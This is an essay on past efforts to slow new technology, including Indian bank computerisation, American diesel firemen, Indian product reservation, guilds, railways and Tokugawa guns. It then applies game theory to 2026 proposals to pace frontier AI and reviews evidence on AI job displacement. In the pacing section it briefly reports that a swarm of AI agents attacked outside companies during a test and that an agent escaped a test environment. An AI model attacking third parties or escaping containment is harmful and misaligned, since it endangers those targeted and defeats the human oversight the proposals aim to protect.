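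Arbitration in 1980 broke down on technical grounds. At the end of 1981, a national tribunal decided a separate dispute between the Reserve Bank and its staff. The tribunal let the bank use computers in many departments as long as they displaced no more than 10 percent of staff. The ruling didn't cover the commercial banks, but their association reopened talks with the unions and reached the 1983 agreement.

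When that agreement expired, the banks negotiated another, which they signed in March 1987 and which was stricter in some ways. The 1983 agreement had let rural and small-town branches with more than 15 clerks use machines for customers' accounts, but the new one kept machines out of those branches altogether. It also limited each machine to 256 kilobytes of memory and to a single job, such as savings accounts or loans, so a customer with two kinds of business still had to visit two counters. Machine operators got an extra 350 rupees a month.

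Rangarajan's first committee had planned for 30,000 branch machines by the end of 1989. The 1987 agreement allowed 5,700 by that September, and the Reserve Bank of India counted 4,776, of which 3,409 were in live use. The banks hadn't reached even the lower limit, so it can't have been the only thing holding them back. In a survey for Rangarajan's second committee, they complained about software faults, poor support from suppliers and union resistance.

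Founding Fuel describes how officials tried to avoid a fight with the unions, which had declared 1984 an "anti-computerisation" year. The first committee had "mechanisation" in its title, and the banks called their computers "Advanced Ledger Posting Machines". Public opinion changed after the railways introduced computerised ticketing in 1986, because passengers no longer had to give up a day's work to book a seat. The second committee, appointed in 1988, could use "computerisation" in its title.

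That committee proposed to fully computerise 2,000 to 2,500 branches between 1990 and 1994, starting with about 500 of the largest. The plan covered only 6 to 7 percent of public sector branches, but most of those it covered were in 30 cities that handled about half of the country's banking business. In March 1990 the finance minister, Madhu Dandavate, promised legislators "rationalisation without tears". According to Parliament of India's *Oral Answers* (1990), he said that the banks would dismiss nobody and would introduce computers only with the unions' consent. When several members asked whether the banks would hire fewer people, he replied, without quite answering, that computers would not affect the "over all employment potential".

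By March 1993 the banks had 6,249 ledger machines in 2,303 branches, about 6 percent of their branches. The committee had wanted to replace these stand-alone machines with systems that handled all of a branch's work, but the banks had begun doing so in only 28 branches, so they had not met its target even though the overall figures look similar to it.

### Private banks and the end of the delay

The government began opening up the economy in 1991, and in 1993 the Reserve Bank began admitting new private banks. ICICI Bank and HDFC Bank opened the following year with computers and no old agreements with clerks. The older banks reached a broader agreement with their unions in late 1993. In 1998 the government's anti-corruption commissioner told public sector banks to computerise 70 percent of their business by the beginning of 2001, mainly to make fraud harder. By March 2010 about 98 percent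 of their branches were fully computerised.

Competition was probably an important reason for this, but the banks would have sped up somewhat anyway, because computers became cheaper, telephone lines improved, and the commissioner's order applied whether or not a bank had lost customers.

Foreign banks had shown much earlier what computers could do. Dandavate told legislators in 1990 that foreign banks in India were five to ten times as profitable as Indian ones, partly because computers let them give better service. Subhashini Ali, a member of parliament, objected that foreign banks had no social obligations. Dandavate agreed, and said the government would look for ways to control them. The foreign banks had few branches, so most customers could not switch to them. The new private banks could grow much larger, so the public sector banks had more reason to worry about them.

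### What happened to the bank clerks

Indian banks employed 79,000 people in 1956, 220,000 in 1969 and 594,000 in 1980. The government had nationalised 14 large banks in 1969 and told them to open branches in places that had none, which required hiring many people. The public sector banks alone had nearly 900,000 staff in the late 1990s. In 2000–01 they offered payments to staff who left voluntarily, and roughly 100,000 did, a little over a tenth of the workforce. By the 2020s, Indian banks employed more than 1.5 million people, about half of them at private banks.

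These figures don't show that the limits on machines saved jobs, because an industry growing this fast can automate a lot without dismissing anyone. Suppose computers halve the staff needed for a given amount of business. Suppose also that the need for staff would otherwise grow by 9 percent a year, as it did in the 1970s, and that 3 percent of employees leave each year. After *t* years, a fully computerised bank needs 0.5 × 1.09^*t* of its original staff, and 0.97^*t* of them are still there. The two are equal after about six years, or about ten if growth is only 4 percent.

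A bank could therefore have phased in computers over six to ten years without dismissing any clerks. The delay, from the 1966 settlement to the spread of computers after 1993, was about three times as long. The promise of no dismissals was probably enough to protect the clerks of 1983 and would have cost little. The limits on machines mainly helped people the banks had yet to hire. That may have been a reasonable aim in a country with very high unemployment, but it provides no natural point at which to lift the limits, because there are always more young people looking for work.

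### What the delay cost

Nobody seems to have worked out the total harm from India's delay, but some of it is on record. Reports on banks' loans to failing companies arrived eight to ten months late. Branches had to submit about 1,300 returns a year, often before they had managed to balance their books. A cheque from another city could take four weeks to clear. After the Reserve Bank computerised clearing between Bombay, Delhi, Calcutta and Madras, it took about one week. At an interest rate of 12 percent, waiting three extra weeks for 10,000 rupees costs the recipient about 70 rupees. That is a small sum for one person, but by 1989 the computers in those four cities were processing about a million cheques and similar payments a day. Many of these were local and had never taken so long.

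In 1992, a securities fraud came to light in which stockbrokers had worked with bank staff to divert money from trading in government bonds into shares. The Reserve Bank's public debt office, which recorded who owned the bonds, had not computerised its work. Business Standard's 1996 editorial *Clerical Vision* blamed the Reserve Bank's "weak-kneed attitude to the unions" for the failure to computerise, which it said had contributed to the fraud.

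Faster records might well have exposed the missing bonds sooner. But the 1981 tribunal had approved computers in many of the Reserve Bank's departments more than ten years earlier, so union opposition can't fully explain why this office went without them. According to the editorial, the State Bank of India had equally strong unions and started using computers in the 1960s. People at several banks also broke the rules deliberately, which computers would have made harder but not impossible. At most, then, the delay helped hide the fraud. The 1983 agreement was not responsible, because it covered the commercial banks and the debt office belonged to the Reserve Bank.

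Indian bank unions still argue against automation, now on wider grounds. AIBOC's *Bank Beats* (2026), a newsletter for bank officers, calls privatisation and automation "the same debate". It complains that a program judges borrowers only from a data set and that customers lose someone they can hold to account. Both complaints are that the technology is worse for some customers, so evidence about how it treats them could settle part of the argument.

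### Firemen on diesel locomotives

Firemen kept the fire going on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives don't need firemen, but in 1933 the firemen's union began making agreements with individual railroads to keep its members on diesels. In 1937 nearly all American railroads signed the National Diesel Agreement, which required a fireman on practically every diesel. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts this history in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (1967).

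Diesels were still uncommon in 1937, so the promise cost the railroads little at first. It became expensive because they later replaced almost all their steam engines with diesels. The 1937 agreement therefore delayed the labour savings from diesels rather than their adoption, which makes it only a partial case of deliberate slowing.

The railroads and the unions were closer than critics suggested when they called the firemen's jobs "featherbedding", or paying people for unnecessary work. Emergency Board No. 154 (1963), a panel appointed by President Kennedy to prevent a national strike, set out both positions. Firemen on freight trains watched the left side of the track, passed signals to the engineer and dealt with engine faults. The railroads accepted that most of this work was necessary, but said that the other crew members could do it. They were content to keep firemen on passenger trains,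 where the cab held only two men. The unions hinted that some jobs in daylight yards and on branch lines could be cut.

In 1956 the railroads, under pressure from other forms of transport, asked for the right to decide when to use firemen. They dropped the request and agreed to leave the rules alone for three years, then raised it again as soon as the three years were up. A presidential commission then studied the question for more than 13 months and collected 15,306 pages of testimony. The commission found that freight and yard engines rarely needed a fireman for safety, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969). The railroads reluctantly accepted the commission's advice, but the unions rejected it.

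The 1963 emergency board tried to separate the job from the person doing it. A railroad could leave a fireman's job empty when it became vacant, unless the union showed that this would endanger safety or overburden the rest of the crew. Existing firemen would get different treatment depending on how long they had worked:

- Men with ten or more years' seniority could stay, or leave with a pension, severance pay or money for retraining.
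- Most men with less than ten years could stay until the railroad offered them a comparable job. It would pay their moving costs and protect them from a loss of earnings for up to five years.
- Men who had worked only irregularly could take severance pay or keep a preferential right to future jobs.
- The railroads could dismiss men hired after it was clear that the job might not last.

The board thought the railroads and the public should both help pay for this, because both had gained from the changes. The proposal sensibly combined gradualism with compensation, but the board could only recommend it, and the unions again refused.

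In August 1963 Congress forced the dispute into arbitration. Time called it the first peacetime arbitration Congress had ever imposed, and reported that the panel had found almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains "not necessary". The panel let the railroads phase out 90 percent of the jobs. Both union representatives dissented, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963).

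Each railroad could list the crews it thought could work without a fireman, and the local union chairman could choose up to 10 percent of them to keep one. Neither the railroads nor a court could challenge his choice. This avoided a dispute over every train and gave the union a reason to save its vetoes for the most dangerous ones.

### How the firemen's jobs outlived the ruling

The law limited the arbitration ruling to two years. When the ruling expired in 1966, the union argued that the old rules had returned, along with the jobs. The court disagreed in 1967 and let the cuts stand. American railway labour law keeps existing work rules in force until the two sides change them through a set procedure, and by 1966 the existing rules allowed for fewer firemen.

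But the railroads had also lost the means to cut any more firemen's jobs. If a crew still had a fireman on the last day of the ruling, the railroad had to keep the job filled even when "the particular fireman on duty dies or retires". The 1937 promise, which the two sides had renewed in 1950, also applied again to any new train service. The court admitted that this might be "turning back the clock".

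The railroads then argued that a new service should not need a fireman if the total number of crews in the district had not risen. A lower court agreed, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe* (1971). The court did let a harvest train that ran every summer continue without a fireman, because the railroad had listed it before the ruling expired. So a railroad that started an entirely new freight service in 1971 had to employ a fireman on it, even though a presidential commission had found the job largely unnecessary nine years earlier.

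The firemen's union had by then merged with others, and in 1972 the combined union agreed with the railroads to let most of the remaining jobs disappear as people left. The ruling that allowed large cuts had come 26 years after the 1937 agreement, and it took another nine years to settle what should happen to the rest. At a rough guess of $7,000 a year each for wages and benefits in the early 1960s, 33,000 firemen cost about $230 million a year. Some of that paid for useful work, so the waste was smaller.

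The Southern Pacific railroad virtually guaranteed its telegraphers their jobs until they died or retired. Time's *An End to Featherbedding* reports that their union then demanded a veto over job cuts on 33 other railroads. The guarantee would have ended with the last of the existing telegraphers, but a veto could have preserved the jobs indefinitely. Time called a later ruling a setback for the telegraphers and expected future negotiations to follow it rather than the Southern Pacific guarantee.

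### Products that only small firms could make

India began reserving products for small manufacturers in 1967. The list grew from 47 products to more than 800 by the late 1970s. The government wanted to create jobs and spread industry beyond the big cities, and small workshops generally employed more people per rupee invested.

To count as small, a firm had to keep its investment in plant and machinery below 750,000 rupees at the start and 10 million rupees (about $230,000) by 2000. When the government reserved a product, larger firms already making it could continue but not expand. A new large producer could enter only if it exported most of its output.

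The policy is another partial case of deliberate slowing, because it didn't ban any particular machine. But a ceiling on machinery comes close to a ban when the better method needs expensive equipment. A successful biscuit or candle maker that wanted a bigger production line had to start exporting, switch products or split into several small firms, so many owners had good reason to stay small.

The government began removing products from the list in earnest in 1997, when an official committee recommended ending the policy. It had removed most of them by 2008. The last 20, including bread, pickles, wax candles, safety matches and glass bangles, came off the list in April 2015.

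The government stopped reserving different products in different years, so the economists Leslie Martin, Shanthi Nataraj and Ann Harrison could compare them. *In with the Big, Out with the Small* (2017) examines what happened to factories when the government stopped reserving a product. It also compares districts where many people had worked in reserved industries with districts where few had.

Employment and wages grew more in districts that had depended more on reserved products. The growth came from firms that entered the newly opened markets and from existing firms that the ceiling had held back, while smaller incumbents tended to shrink. The policy was meant to create jobs but seems to have reduced employment, because the firms it kept out would have hired more people than the firms it protected.

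This result has limits. The government chose which products to free first and may have chosen ones that were about to do well anyway, although comparing many products over several years reduces this concern. The main data come from registered factories, so they miss the smallest workshops. A district can also gain jobs while the owner or an older employee of a small candle factory loses out. The study is strong evidence against the reservation as a way to create jobs in a region, but much weaker evidence about what happened to the people the reservation had protected.

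A machine also won't necessarily create jobs once a government stops restricting it. Larger factories hired more workers partly because they could sell more at lower prices. But running a diesel locomotive without a fireman does not obviously lead a railroad to hire another fireman.

### What ended the delays

| | Indian bank computers | American diesel firemen | Indian reserved products |
|---|---|---|---|
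| Sunset date | Three years, then a new agreement | None in 1937 | None |
| Official reviews | Two committees, bound in practice by union consent | A commission and a board without power, then binding arbitration | Advisory committee in 1997 |
| Outside competition | New private banks from 1994 | Other forms of transport by the 1950s | Imports, especially after 2001 |
| What it protected | Existing staff, and clerical posts through limits on machines | Posts, including those on new trains | A class of firms, including new ones |
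| Time to the main change | About 10 years from the 1983 agreement | 26 years | About 30 years |

A sunset date did little in India because the banks still needed the unions' consent when the date arrived, so the banks had to bargain. If the 1983 agreement had expired and left the banks free to choose, the unions would have had to offer something to get a new one. In the American case, the sunset date applied to the relaxation rather than the restriction. After two years the railroads lost the power to cut more jobs, but the promise of a fireman on every new train remained. A government that wants a delay to end should therefore state that the restriction lapses automatically and that employers may then adopt the technology without further permission. Germany's parliament provided that kind of clarity for coal in 2007, when it set an end date for the subsidies.

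Reviews produced good information in all three cases but changed little by themselves. Rangarajan's committees knew that banks needed far more computers, yet they planned around the union agreements. The American commission's findings mattered only after Congress made arbitration binding. The Indian committee of 1997 had no power either, and the government took another 18 years to finish carrying out its recommendations. It probably helps to decide in advance what a review can change, and to have restrictions expire unless renewed.

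In all three cases, competition came before the main change. Imports made India's reservation particularly hard to defend. By 2001 the government had lifted its last general import quotas, so large Chinese factories could sell Indians products that large Indian factories were not allowed to make. But competition ends delays slowly and unreliably. The railroads lost business to other forms of transport for years before they could cut the firemen's jobs, and Dandavate first thought about how to control the foreign banks. And because all three delays ended under competitive pressure, they can't show that a delay would never end without it.

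The distinction between protecting current workers and protecting their positions is perhaps the most useful for designing a delay. Suppose the railroads had promised all 33,000 firemen of 1963 a job for life but hired no more, and 5 percent of the remaining firemen had left each year. About 20,000 would still have been working after ten years and 12,000 after twenty. A rule protecting the positions would have kept all 33,000 filled for as long as the trains ran, and added more whenever a railroad started a new service.

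Protecting people is still expensive in the early years, but the cost falls every year without anyone having to win a vote or a court case. The group that benefits also shrinks, so it has less power to extend the arrangement. India's reservation instead enlarged the group that benefited, because each new small firm that began making a reserved product had a reason to oppose lifting the restriction.

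## Whether one country or company can hold back alone

All three of those delays ended after outside competition arrived. Anyone who slows a technology therefore has to consider what happens if rivals do not slow down too.

### The problem as a game

Suppose two countries that are trading partners each decide how fast a new machine may spread. If both go slowly, each gains 10 a year. A country that goes fast loses 4 a year because the disruption outweighs the extra output. But if only one country goes fast, its firms also take business worth 6 from the other country's firms.

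| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| A goes fast | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

A gains 2 by going fast, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both go fast and get 6 each, although each would get 10 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma exists only because the business that changes hands (6) is worth more than the loss from disruption (4). If only 3 changed hands, a country going fast alone would get 9 instead of 10, and both countries would do best to go slowly whatever the other did. Less business changes hands when a country is isolated or the product doesn't cross borders. Dimon's truckers are fairly safe from foreign competition, because a Chinese firm can't haul freight from Dallas to Denver unless American law allows it. A country that slows AI in software or translation could lose customers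 abroad within months.

A monopoly also removes the dilemma, because one owner makes both decisions and only has to compare 10 with 6. AT&T had few rivals, so it could take decades to automate its switchboards without losing many callers.

Otherwise the players need a rule. A penalty of more than 2 for going fast would be enough if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught 40 percent, the penalty would have to be more than 5. The players may not need a court if they choose again every year and each goes slowly only as long as the other does. A player that cheats then gains 2 in the first year and loses 4 in every later one. But this works only if the other side notices quickly, and it fails if a single year's lead is enough to win for good.

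### Guild towns and the villages around them

Medieval and early modern towns often faced this problem on a small scale, because merchants could escape a town's guild rules by taking the work to nearby villages. In 1314 Ghent got the count of Flanders to ban most weaving within five miles of the town, and its militia went out to break village looms.

York lost much of its cloth trade to the villages and small towns of the West Riding. Its councillors explained in 1561 that clothmakers around Halifax, Leeds and Wakefield had water mills close by, and that poor people could live more cheaply there. In 1555 Parliament had limited country weavers to two looms each to protect towns, but it exempted Yorkshire.

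The bans on the ribbon loom also left out a competitor. The imperial edict of 1685 did not apply in Basel, which lay outside the German empire. A Basel manufacturer had smuggled a loom out of the Netherlands in the late 1660s, and the city's merchants later placed such looms in village cottages, over the protests of guild ribbon makers. By the 1780s the villages around Basel had more than 2,000 of them. Ribbon makers in German towns that kept the ban were protected from local machines, but they still had to compete with cheaper Swiss ribbons.

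Guild rules lasted longer where a state also enforced them in the countryside. The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie has studied the worsted weavers of Württemberg, whose guilds covered both villages and towns and had the duke's support. The guilds kept their restrictions for about two centuries. Enforcement solved the weavers' coordination problem, but it did not make the restrictions good for the region, which stayed poor.

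### Railways in Austria and Russia

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) that some nineteenth-century rulers blocked industry that would have made their countries richer because new technology can weaken a ruler's hold on power. Blocking is most likely when political competition is limited but the ruler still feels threatened. A very secure ruler has little to fear from new technology, and a ruler with strong political competitors risks losing power by falling behind. A foreign military threat makes blocking less likely, because a ruler whose country stays backward may lose it to a neighbour.

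The Austrian emperor Francis I banned new factories in Vienna in 1802, partly because he feared a crowd of poor workers in the capital. He reportedly rejected a plan for a steam railway to the north because it might bring revolution into the country. The empire's first long railway, from Linz to Budweis, used horses and had curves too sharp and slopes too steep for later steam engines.

In Russia, finance minister Egor Kankrin thought railways encouraged needless travel and added to the restlessness of the age. Tsar Nicholas I overruled most of his ministers in 1842 and ordered a line from St Petersburg to Moscow, but he remained wary of factories. After the European revolutions of 1848, his government banned new spinning mills and iron foundries in Moscow. In 1850 Russia had about 500 kilometres of railway, while the German states had nearly 6,000.

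Russia's delay in building railways hurt it in the Crimean War of 1853–56. Britain and France could send troops to the Crimea by sea in about three weeks. Russia had no railway south of Moscow, and its reinforcements could take three months to arrive over bad roads. British contractors built a short railway from the harbour at Balaklava to the siege lines in about seven weeks. Russia lost, and in 1857 the new tsar, Alexander II, ordered a national network. Russia's railways grew from about 1,000 kilometres in 1855 to almost 23,000 in 1880. The defeat also contributed to the freeing of the serfs in 1861.

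Austria is a weaker example than Russia of military rivalry ending a country's unilateral delay. Francis died in 1835, his successor approved a steam railway the next year, and in 1841 the government began building lines itself, without a lost war forcing it to. But an early delay can weaken a country long after its rulers have changed their minds. Austria was still behind in 1866, when Prussia could bring its armies to the border on five railway lines and Austria had only one for most of its northern army. Prussia won in seven weeks, helped by faster-loading rifles that Austria had not adopted.

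The rulers did have reason to fear that industrialising could lose them power. Railway workers led the Russian general strike of October 1905, which made Nicholas II concede an elected parliament. But a tsar who refused to industrialise could lose wars to foreign rivals that did.

### Guns in Japan

Japan is the usual example of a country that held back alone. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers and armies were using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then chose to return to the sword. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, concentrated gunmaking in a few places and required a licence for orders. By Perrin's account, they and the samurai class disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. Perrin, a professor of English,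 had nuclear arms in mind and wanted to show that people could give up a weapon.

Historians have disputed most of this. Conrad Totman objected soon after the book appeared that the long peace explains the decline, since there was little need for new guns without wars. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and gunnery schools continued to teach. David Howell's research on firearms in Tokugawa Japan shows that villagers also had large numbers of guns, mostly for driving boar and deer away from crops. The shoguns registered and restricted these guns but did not renounce them. Japan seems to have kept its guns but stopped improving them, probably in large part because demand was low.

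Japan could let its weapons fall behind because nobody was in a position to exploit it. The shoguns had defeated their main domestic rivals by 1615 and limited foreign trade to a few closely watched channels, and for two centuries no foreign power seriously threatened to invade.

That changed in the nineteenth century. News of Britain's victory over China in 1842 alarmed Japanese officials, and one domain was already casting modern cannon when American warships arrived in 1853 to demand a treaty. In the 1860s the shogunate and its domestic opponents both bought Western rifles. By the time those opponents overthrew it in 1868, the shogunate had lost both its isolation and its monopoly on force.

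### The proposals to pace AI

The AI industry's proposals of 2026 are mainly about the pace of development, and their supporters describe the problem in roughly game-theoretic terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. They say no lab can slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure".

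Anthropic had already said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. But under American competition law, rivals who agree to limit what they produce risk prosecution. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that labs worry about antitrust scrutiny even when they work together on safety. A joint slowdown is the hardest case legally, so the labs probably need a government to require it or at least permit it.

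In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to taking the first step without waiting for anyone else.

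*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists what it would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- assessing the risks of a model when its training or internal use begins, as well as at release
- testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or further training
- embedded evaluators
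- a wait before a much more capable model may help to build the next one
- capability thresholds that a company may not pass without matching gains in safety

The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding or control. Amodei suggests starting at 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency extend it. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment, but will still use the new model for safety and security work.

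The gap between 14 days and 90 makes sense when companies are racing each other. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If only one company waited 90 days for each model, it could lose its whole lead on the first one, but it could withstand a 14-day wait.

Olle Häggström (2026) thinks it is also nearly useless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that six more generations of models will bring AI to the point where nobody can stop it, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. On the same assumption, the proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger. Both totals are generous because they assume that researchers make no other progress while they wait.

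Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Labs could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026) argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that this amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh on a proposal meant as a starting point, but a limit can't change anyone's payoff in the game if it has no set level, no one to check it and no penalty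 for breaking it.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to make the agreement. He hopes for a deal in 2027 among the G20, whose members include the United States and China, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his proposed Manchester Compact would require that people can step in and direct AI systems, that companies report incidents and that outsiders check safety. These requirements would slow AI only if systems failed to meet them.

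| | Whom it binds | Who checks | Place of social adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, voluntarily | Embedded evaluators, with no power to punish | Minor |
| Amodei's outline for a law | Companies at or near the frontier | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Minor |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Every leading lab, if all agree | Nobody named | Society decides how far AI may exceed people |
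| Burnham's compact | Governments that sign | Independent checkers, not yet named | Secondary to human control |

The United States already has a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

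### What the extra time is for

Most of these proposals would give more time to engineers rather than to workers. Amodei names "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI and welcomes more time for public deliberation, but his main reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies during a test. After the same attack, Altman spoke of giving society time to "harden" around new capabilities, in remarks quoted by Axios.

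*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) applies gradualism to governments instead of workers. Leicht thinks slower AI progress could let institutions keep up and so reduce the need for harsher rules later. A legislature can't regulate AI well if passing a bill takes longer than building a new generation of models. Firms that defend against cyberattacks may still be dealing with one model when a freely available equivalent comes out.

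Slower development does not necessarily mean slower adoption. Leicht describes a popular version of pacing in which companies put less computing power into research and more into running the models they already have. That would leave more capacity to serve customers, so it could make existing AI cheaper and displace some workers sooner. Delaying the next model might give a year or more to workers whose jobs only a future model could do, but it would not help a bookkeeper whose work a current model can do.

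### Whether a slowdown favours the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) points out that a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, since that revenue would continue. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says that slowing the frontier protects the leading companies from competitors. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading when it announced its voluntary steps. Investors may have welcomed a safer company or expected rules that would hold back its rivals, but they evidently did not see the steps as a serious sacrifice.

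In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him design the rules. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices for a fifth of an employee's pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the one between Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company it audited, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

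The November outline would meet part of this objection by making outside testing compulsory and letting the testers block a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness and leave American states free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company seeking only protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. But the outline doesn't answer Karpf's question about pay, and a well-funded agency would have to compete with the labs for the same few experts.

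How much a slowdown helps the leader also depends on its form. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier mainly delays whoever is ahead and gives everyone else time to catch up. A fixed cap on computing power for research would preserve the existing ranking, and expensive testing could keep out newcomers while the largest companies paid for it easily. Leaders of several competing companies endorsed the September essay within hours, which counts against the idea that a slowdown would help only Anthropic, though all of them might still gain at the expense of smaller firms. Jensen Huang, who disagreed with the essay, also has an interest in the outcome, because he runs Nvidia, which sells the labs the chips they use to compete.

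### Slowing down without an agreement

Labs have already held back alone for short periods. Anthropic postponed training its next model, and OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a test environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI describes the pause as having "a real competitive cost" and argues that only shared rules can keep cautious labs from falling behind.

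Häggström would have Anthropic stop anyway. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. In terms of the game, suppose each player that goes fast adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster that costs both players 100. Racing then costs a player another 5, and slowing down becomes the better choice even if the other player races:

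| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A 10, B 10 | A −1, B 7 |
| A goes fast | A 7, B −1 | A −4, B −4 |

If the chance is below 2 percent, the dilemma returns. People who disagree about stopping alone may therefore disagree mostly about the size of the danger. They also disagree about whether one company's withdrawal would reduce it. If a company stopped and a less careful lab took over its customers and researchers, the total risk might hardly fall. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's own effort to lead also pushes other labs to go faster.

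A country can hold back alone more easily than a company can, because it can bind all of its labs at once. *America First* considers the argument that the United States could slow AI alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. Leicht thinks that Congress and the president may soon be willing to try this, with or without a deal with China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that a small Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims, since military strength also depends on factories, energy, alliances and other factors.

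But Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If the legal wait added 12 to 18 months over six generations, it would use up all of that lead unless China also slowed down or had trouble getting chips. Amodei wants both, through safety talks and strict controls on chip exports. The controls could make China less willing to cooperate, although the United States could also offer to ease them. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps when one side chooses to report a problem, but neither side can use it to find out whether the other is secretly training a faster model.

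## Measures to slow the adoption of AI

Pacing agreements between labs would mostly affect future models. Employers are already deciding what to do with current models, and governments, unions and courts have begun to respond. Few of their measures limit how fast an employer may adopt AI. Most deal with dismissals, whereas AI seems so far to have reduced employment mainly by leading employers to hire fewer young people.

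### How fast AI is displacing workers

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of the total. In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694.

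The count depends on employers' own explanations, and a company may prefer to tell investors about automation than about weak sales. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) doubted in October that labour data supported the claims. Announced cuts are also only plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, expects to make its cuts by 2030. Even taken at face value, the count is small compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41 percent from 2025, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), although more than half of that fall was in government.

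A count of layoffs also misses jobs that employers never fill. In November the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs.

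That estimate doesn't show how many of the missing jobs are due to AI. The paper notes that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The decline also began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms had reorganised any work around AI. The size of the gap depends on the assumed trend. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extended the 1.9 percent yearly growth of 2015–19 in a group of white-collar industries and found about twice as many missing jobs. Assuming half a percentage point more growth a year for seven years adds roughly 1.2 million.

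Payroll records suggest that AI may be reducing employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It found no economy-wide displacement up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI, while it had grown by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

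Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Interest rates alone would not explain that pattern. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

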